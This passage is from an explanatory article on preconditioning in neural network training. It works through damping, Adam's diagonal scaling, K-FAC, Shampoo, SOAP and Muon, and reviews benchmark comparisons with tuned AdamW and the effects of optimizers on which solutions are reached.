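The stability limit and the condition number now depend on this matrix instead of H. If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, choosing P = H⁻¹, as Newton's method does, turns this matrix into the identity, so every direction has curvature 1. For the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, P has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. It turns the gradient (100x, y) into (x, y), so one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum from any starting point. A weaker choice, P = H^(−1/2), leaves curvatures of 10 and 1, which lowers the condition number from 100 to 10.

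### What preconditioning costs

A large network's Hessian is too big to store or invert, so practical methods use rough estimates. Underestimating a curvature can make the error grow. If P is based on an estimate of 0.01 for a direction whose curvature is 1, a step with η = 1 multiplies the error in that direction by −99. The usual protection is damping, which adds a constant δ to every estimated eigenvalue before inverting. With δ = 1, the bowl's curvatures become 0.99 and 0.5 after preconditioning, so the condition number is still only about 2.

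Negative curvature is a second obstacle. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) notes that Newton's method may fail to lower the loss, or even to converge, when the curvature is negative. On the saddle (x² − y²)/2, for example, a Newton step from any starting position lands on the saddle point, although moving away from that point along y would lower the loss. Many methods therefore use only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which has no negative curvature with the usual loss functions.

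Preconditioning also amplifies gradient noise along flat directions. With noise variances of 100 in the bowl's steep direction and 1 in its flat direction, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 left an average loss of 0.0025 in the flat direction. Preconditioning with P = H⁻¹ and η = 1 raises this to 0.5, the same as in the steep direction.

The problem grows with the number of flat directions. In the noisy quadratic model with 10,000 curvatures and one example per batch, noise leaves a loss of about 2.4η under plain descent for small η, and about 2,500η under descent with P = H⁻¹. To match the loss of plain descent, the preconditioned method needs a step size about a thousand times smaller. The error in the flattest direction would then shrink about ten times faster than under plain descent, but the error in the steepest would shrink about a thousand times more slowly. Larger batches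 reduce the noise, so preconditioning can help more.

### Normalizing inputs and layers

The simplest preconditioner acts on the data. In the linear model whose steep direction came from a useless input with mean square 100, dividing that input by 10 lowers its curvature to 1. Centring the inputs works in a similar way if the model has an intercept b. With μ as the mean input,

w·x + b = w·(x − μ) + (b + w·μ)

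so centring changes the coordinates but not the functions that the model can represent. In the example with 100 uncentred inputs and an intercept, it lowers the condition number from about 10,400 to 1.

The inputs to a network's later layers change as the earlier layers learn, so batch normalization recalculates their means and variances for every minibatch. The output for one example then depends on the others in the batch, which makes batch normalization more than a change of coordinates.

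In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues tested how batch normalization affects curvature by removing it from networks that had it and adding it to networks that did not. Without it, the outliers were larger in ResNet-32, in a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They compared ratios because absolute curvature means little here. Multiplying the weights before a normalization step by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by 100.

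They proposed that batch normalization speeds up training by suppressing outliers. Earlier work had found that training became slow and unstable when the means and variances came from the whole dataset instead of each minibatch, so they predicted that outliers would persist in that case. Their comparison of two ResNet-32 networks, described earlier, confirmed the prediction. The network with full-dataset statistics kept its outliers and trained much more slowly.

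However, the slower network also needed a step size 100 times smaller, according to an appendix, and at least 400 initial steps with a step size of zero while its statistics settled. A smaller step size alone slows progress in every flat direction. Sharpness cannot explain why the smaller step size was necessary, because the two networks had about the same sharpness. Something else about full-dataset statistics must have made larger steps fail, so the test does not show how much of the delay the outliers caused.

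Language models usually normalize each internal vector by its size and then multiply each entry by a learned scale. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies these scales, which make up only 80,640 of the 1.03 billion parameters in one Llama-style model. In the usual design, they add nothing to what the network can compute, because the next weight matrix could absorb them. But removing them from a model with 0.12 billion parameters raised the final loss by about 0.015, even after the step size was retuned.

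They explain the benefit as a form of preconditioning. Let a scale γ multiply a weight w, so that the effective weight is γw. Under gradient flow, it approaches its target at a rate of

(γ² + w²)(target − γw)

Starting from γ = 1 and w = 0, the factor γ² + w² grows from 1 to about 6 if the target is 3, whereas it would stay at 1 without the scale. But the curvature grows by the same factor. Without the scales, all the curvatures in the simplified model are equal, so plain gradient descent could finish in one step. The theorem therefore proves that gradient flow is faster, not that the problem is better conditioned, and the experiment is better evidence that the scales help.

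### Adam and correlated parameters

Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and updates

new w = w − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (AdamW also applies weight decay.) Apart from the averaging in m, this is preconditioning with a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/√v.

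In the bowl, the first gradient at (1, 1) is (100, 1), so √v is also 100 and 1, and Adam moves both parameters equally far. Near the minimum, noise makes up most of the gradient. If the noise variances are 100 and 1, √v is 10 and 1. Dividing the curvatures of 100 and 1 by these values leaves 10 and 1, so the condition number falls from 100 to its square root, 10.

Adam can't do this when the steep direction mixes several parameters. Consider a Hessian with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which arises in linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is 0.99. Its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the condition number is 199. Scaling the two coordinates by a and b gives a matrix with trace a² + b² and determinant 0.0199a²b². The condition number rises with trace²/determinant, which here equals

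(a² + b²)²/(0.0199a²b²)

This is smallest when a = b, and equal scaling leaves the condition number at 199. No diagonal preconditioner can improve it.

A better estimate of the Hessian's diagonal does not seem to help much in practice either. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) tested Sophia, an optimizer that estimates this diagonal directly, and found no significant speedup over AdamW for language models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters.

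Adam still moves much further along flat directions than gradient descent does. The 2024 study whose projection experiments showed that networks learn mainly in the bulk subspace also measured this in a small transformer trained on 1,000 film-review sentences. The effective step size for each subspace is the movement along the gradient's projection relative to the length of that projection. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps.

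| Optimizer | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

With β = 0.9, momentum should increase progress along very flat directions about tenfold, close to the measured factor of 8. In the dominant subspace, successive steps partly cancel, so the average step stays small. Adam without momentum has an effective step size 14 times as large in the bulk as in the dominant subspace, so its diagonal scaling must adjust for some of the difference in curvature. Across the team's experiments, a larger effective step size in the bulk was associated with faster training.

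### Why Adam helps transformers

Adam's advantage over SGD is especially large in transformers. One explanation is that a transformer's blocks, such as the embedding, attention and output matrices, differ so much in curvature that no single step size suits them all. Another is that text contains many rare tokens, whose weights have low curvature and learn slowly under SGD.

The tests by Wen and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Adam-mini, a variant that saves memory by sharing one scale across each block of parameters, was at most 5% slower than AdamW. Most of Adam's benefit therefore does not require a separate scale for every parameter. This result does not rule out the second explanation, because the weights for a single token can also form a block.

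The rare-token explanation has more direct evidence, because unbalanced labels slowed SGD even without text or a transformer. It also fits current practice, since users of the newer matrix-based optimizers often keep Adam for the embedding and output layers, where each token has its own weights. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Adam worked better in those layers than a one-sided version of Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer.

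The two explanations overlap because rare tokens are one source of unequal curvature between groups of weights. Imbalance is the better-tested cause, but it may not explain the differences between hidden layers.

### Using the structure of a weight matrix

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Matrix-based optimizers avoid this block by working separately with the layer's inputs and outputs.

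For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps running averages of two small matrices:

A = average of xxᵀ, and S = average of δδᵀ

The curvature of the layer depends on products of entries from both xxᵀ and δδᵀ. K-FAC replaces the average of these products by the product of the averages, as if x and δ were independent. It then adds damping, inverts both matrices and replaces the layer's gradient G by

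S⁻¹ G A⁻¹

In the standard version, δ is computed using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, so the result estimates the Fisher information. The two matrices for the example layer have 34 million entries in total. K-FAC leaves out the curvature that links different layers.

Shampoo needs only the gradient matrix G. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, describe its two running averages, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG. The original update is

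L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Qiu and colleagues report that later work found square roots better than fourth roots. SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. It finds the eigenvectors of L and R, rotates the gradient into the coordinates they define, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Each of Adam's scales then applies to a combination of parameters instead of a single parameter.

The two inputs with correlation 0.99 show the difference. Suppose that the layer has one output and that label noise makes up most of the gradient. The noise covariance is then proportional to the Hessian, which gives the following condition numbers:

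| Optimizer | Condition number it meets |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent or Adam | 199 |
| Shampoo with fourth roots | 53 |
| Shampoo with square roots, or SOAP | 14 |
| K-FAC without damping | 1 |

Muon stores no curvature estimate, only a running average M of the gradient matrix. M can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions in the layer's outputs and inputs, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of each pair of directions. Muon in effect replaces every singular value with 1, so its update is approximately UVᵀ. Shampoo's original update gives the same result when L and R are computed from the current gradient alone, because each inverse fourth root then divides every singular value by its square root.

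The gradient matrix with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5) has singular values 100 and 1. In its first step, Adam rescales every entry to 1, which gives a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker component is lost. Muon produces the identity matrix, in which both components have strength 1. But Muon cannot help a layer with a single output, because the gradient has only one singular value, so Muon fixes the length of the step and leaves its direction unchanged.

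Calculating the singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes every singular value towards 1. The simplest such polynomial is 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which raises a singular value of 0.1 to 0.66 after five rounds and 0.998 after eight. Muon uses a higher-degree polynomial that works faster.

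*Normalize-Then-Precondition* (2026) reports that q rounds on an m × n matrix take computation proportional to qmns, where s is the shorter side. On a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with batches of 4 million tokens, five rounds add about 0.5% to the computation for the gradient. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it does not store v, while SOAP needs considerably more because it stores matrices and their eigenvectors.

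In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images and found that Muon's updates had a much smaller share in the dominant subspace than those of SGD or AdamW. Muon's orthogonalization step, which sets the singular values to 1, caused much of this shift. But orthogonalization also enlarges weak components that are only noise, and even a small movement along a steep direction can cause oscillation. For example, with a single weight, Muon moves by η at every step, however close the minimum is.

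Kim and colleagues reduced the oscillation by evaluating gradients increasingly close to an average of past parameters. A 720-million-parameter language model trained this way reached Muon's final performance in 1.51 times fewer steps.

### Comparisons with well-tuned AdamW

Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues showed that a poorly tuned baseline can easily produce such a figure. In a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's step size made training up to twice as fast.

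One study compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one's settings separately. It measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needed. The fastest methods all used matrices, but their advantage shrank from at most 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon did best with about 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, and SOAP overtook it with more data.

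Qiu and colleagues found no such decline in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The researchers adjusted the step size for each layer's dimensions and made weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width. When they used a scaling rule designed for AdamW instead, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

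Tuning could therefore explain part of the disagreement. For their 1.2-billion-parameter models, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models and checked the result with a full search for AdamW. Errors in the settings for Muon or SOAP would have lowered their measured speedups. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation.

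Batch size also affects how optimizers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two variants of Adam that reduce gradient noise beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to the small batches in the benchmark's most carefully tuned runs, which held 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in their own runs. The noisy quadratic model also predicts that strong preconditioning helps more with large batches.

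Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA extended the comparison to much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. They trained the models on up to 3 trillion tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW, and they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results deteriorated. An improved version of SOAP slightly outperformed Muon. The original SOAP had produced loss spikes with large batches because its eigenvectors lagged behind the current gradients. Updating the eigenvectors at every step helped remove the spikes.

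Khona and colleagues chose step sizes so that updates had the same typical size across optimizers. This comparison is fair only if the same update size suits every optimizer, and Qiu and colleagues argue that matching Muon's updates to Adam's is the wrong rule as models get wider. Still, the experiments by Khona and colleagues do not support Wen and colleagues' forecast that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Developers have also adopted Muon for large models, including Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

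### How much curvature information is left to use

Abreu and colleagues asked how many steps a nearly exact Gauss–Newton method would save. They trained Llama-style models with 45 million and 150 million parameters. At each step, they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. They ran Muon on this simplified problem to find an approximate minimum, then searched along the line towards it for the best step length. This amounts to preconditioning with the inverse Gauss–Newton matrix without storing it.

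The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25, with batches so large that larger ones would not have reduced the number of steps.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| SOAP | 292 |
| Gauss–Newton within each layer | 78 |
| Full Gauss–Newton | 54 |

Full Gauss–Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. Most of this gain remained when the method left out the curvature that links different layers, even though Granziol and Juarev's measurements suggest that these links account for most of the Hessian's squared size. Existing optimizers therefore seem to lose more speed from their approximations within each layer than from ignoring the links between layers.

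These figures include only updates to the real network. Each update required many steps of Muon on the simplified problem, so the method takes far too much computation for ordinary training. Abreu and colleagues present it as a target for methods that need less computation.

### Does the preconditioner change the solution?

If a loss has only one minimum, a preconditioner can change only the speed of training. With many solutions, it can also change which one the optimizer reaches. In the earlier regression with inputs x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y, any weights with p + 0.1q = 1 fit perfectly. Starting from zero, different preconditioners lead to different solutions:

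| Preconditioner | Share of the prediction from the weaker input |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Adam's scaling | 9% |
| Inverse of the Hessian's diagonal | 50% |
| Inverse of the full Hessian along its curved direction | 1% |

The last method takes one step to reach the same solution as gradient descent. The gradient already points along the only direction with curvature, so the preconditioner changes just its length.

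Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, analysed this effect in linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Starting from zero, a fixed preconditioner P leads to the solution with the smallest value of

wᵀP⁻¹w

among all those that fit the data. They compared gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. It matters which data this matrix comes from. If it comes from the training examples alone, the final solution is the same as for gradient descent. If it describes the whole population of possible inputs, which one can estimate from extra unlabelled data, the solution usually changes.

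The population version of natural gradient descent does best when labels are noisy. With γ parameters per training example and label noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds at least σ²/(γ − 1) to the squared error on new data, and this version adds only that minimum. With accurate labels, gradient descent has lower error if the true weights are about equally large in all directions, while natural gradient descent has lower error if they are concentrated in directions where the inputs vary little.

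Amari and colleagues saw the same tendencies in small two-layer networks trained to imitate another network. As they added label noise, gradient descent's error on new data grew faster than natural gradient descent's. A preconditioner between the two sometimes did better than both. Their theory covers only fixed preconditioners, so it does not apply to Adam. Even with noisy labels, gradient descent can do better than natural gradient descent if training stops early.

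The choice of optimizer may also affect how much a network forgets. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo kept more of their accuracy on earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and had internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions. When networks learned the digits two at a time, those trained with Adam were accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

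Pascanu and colleagues suggest that a non-diagonal preconditioner avoids unnecessary movement, which would disturb what the network has already learned. Their experiments fit this explanation but do not isolate it, and the researchers present them as illustrations, not as a new method. They also describe a preconditioner that deliberately slows learning by multiplying each parameter's step by a power of the parameter's size. Small weights then barely move, so training favours solutions in which many weights stay close to zero.

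Ordinary language-model training has shown little sign of such differences so far. Wen and colleagues found that the relationship between training and validation loss was roughly the same for all the optimizers they tested. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 193 billion tokens had a lower validation loss than the AdamW model, but it averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the AdamW model.
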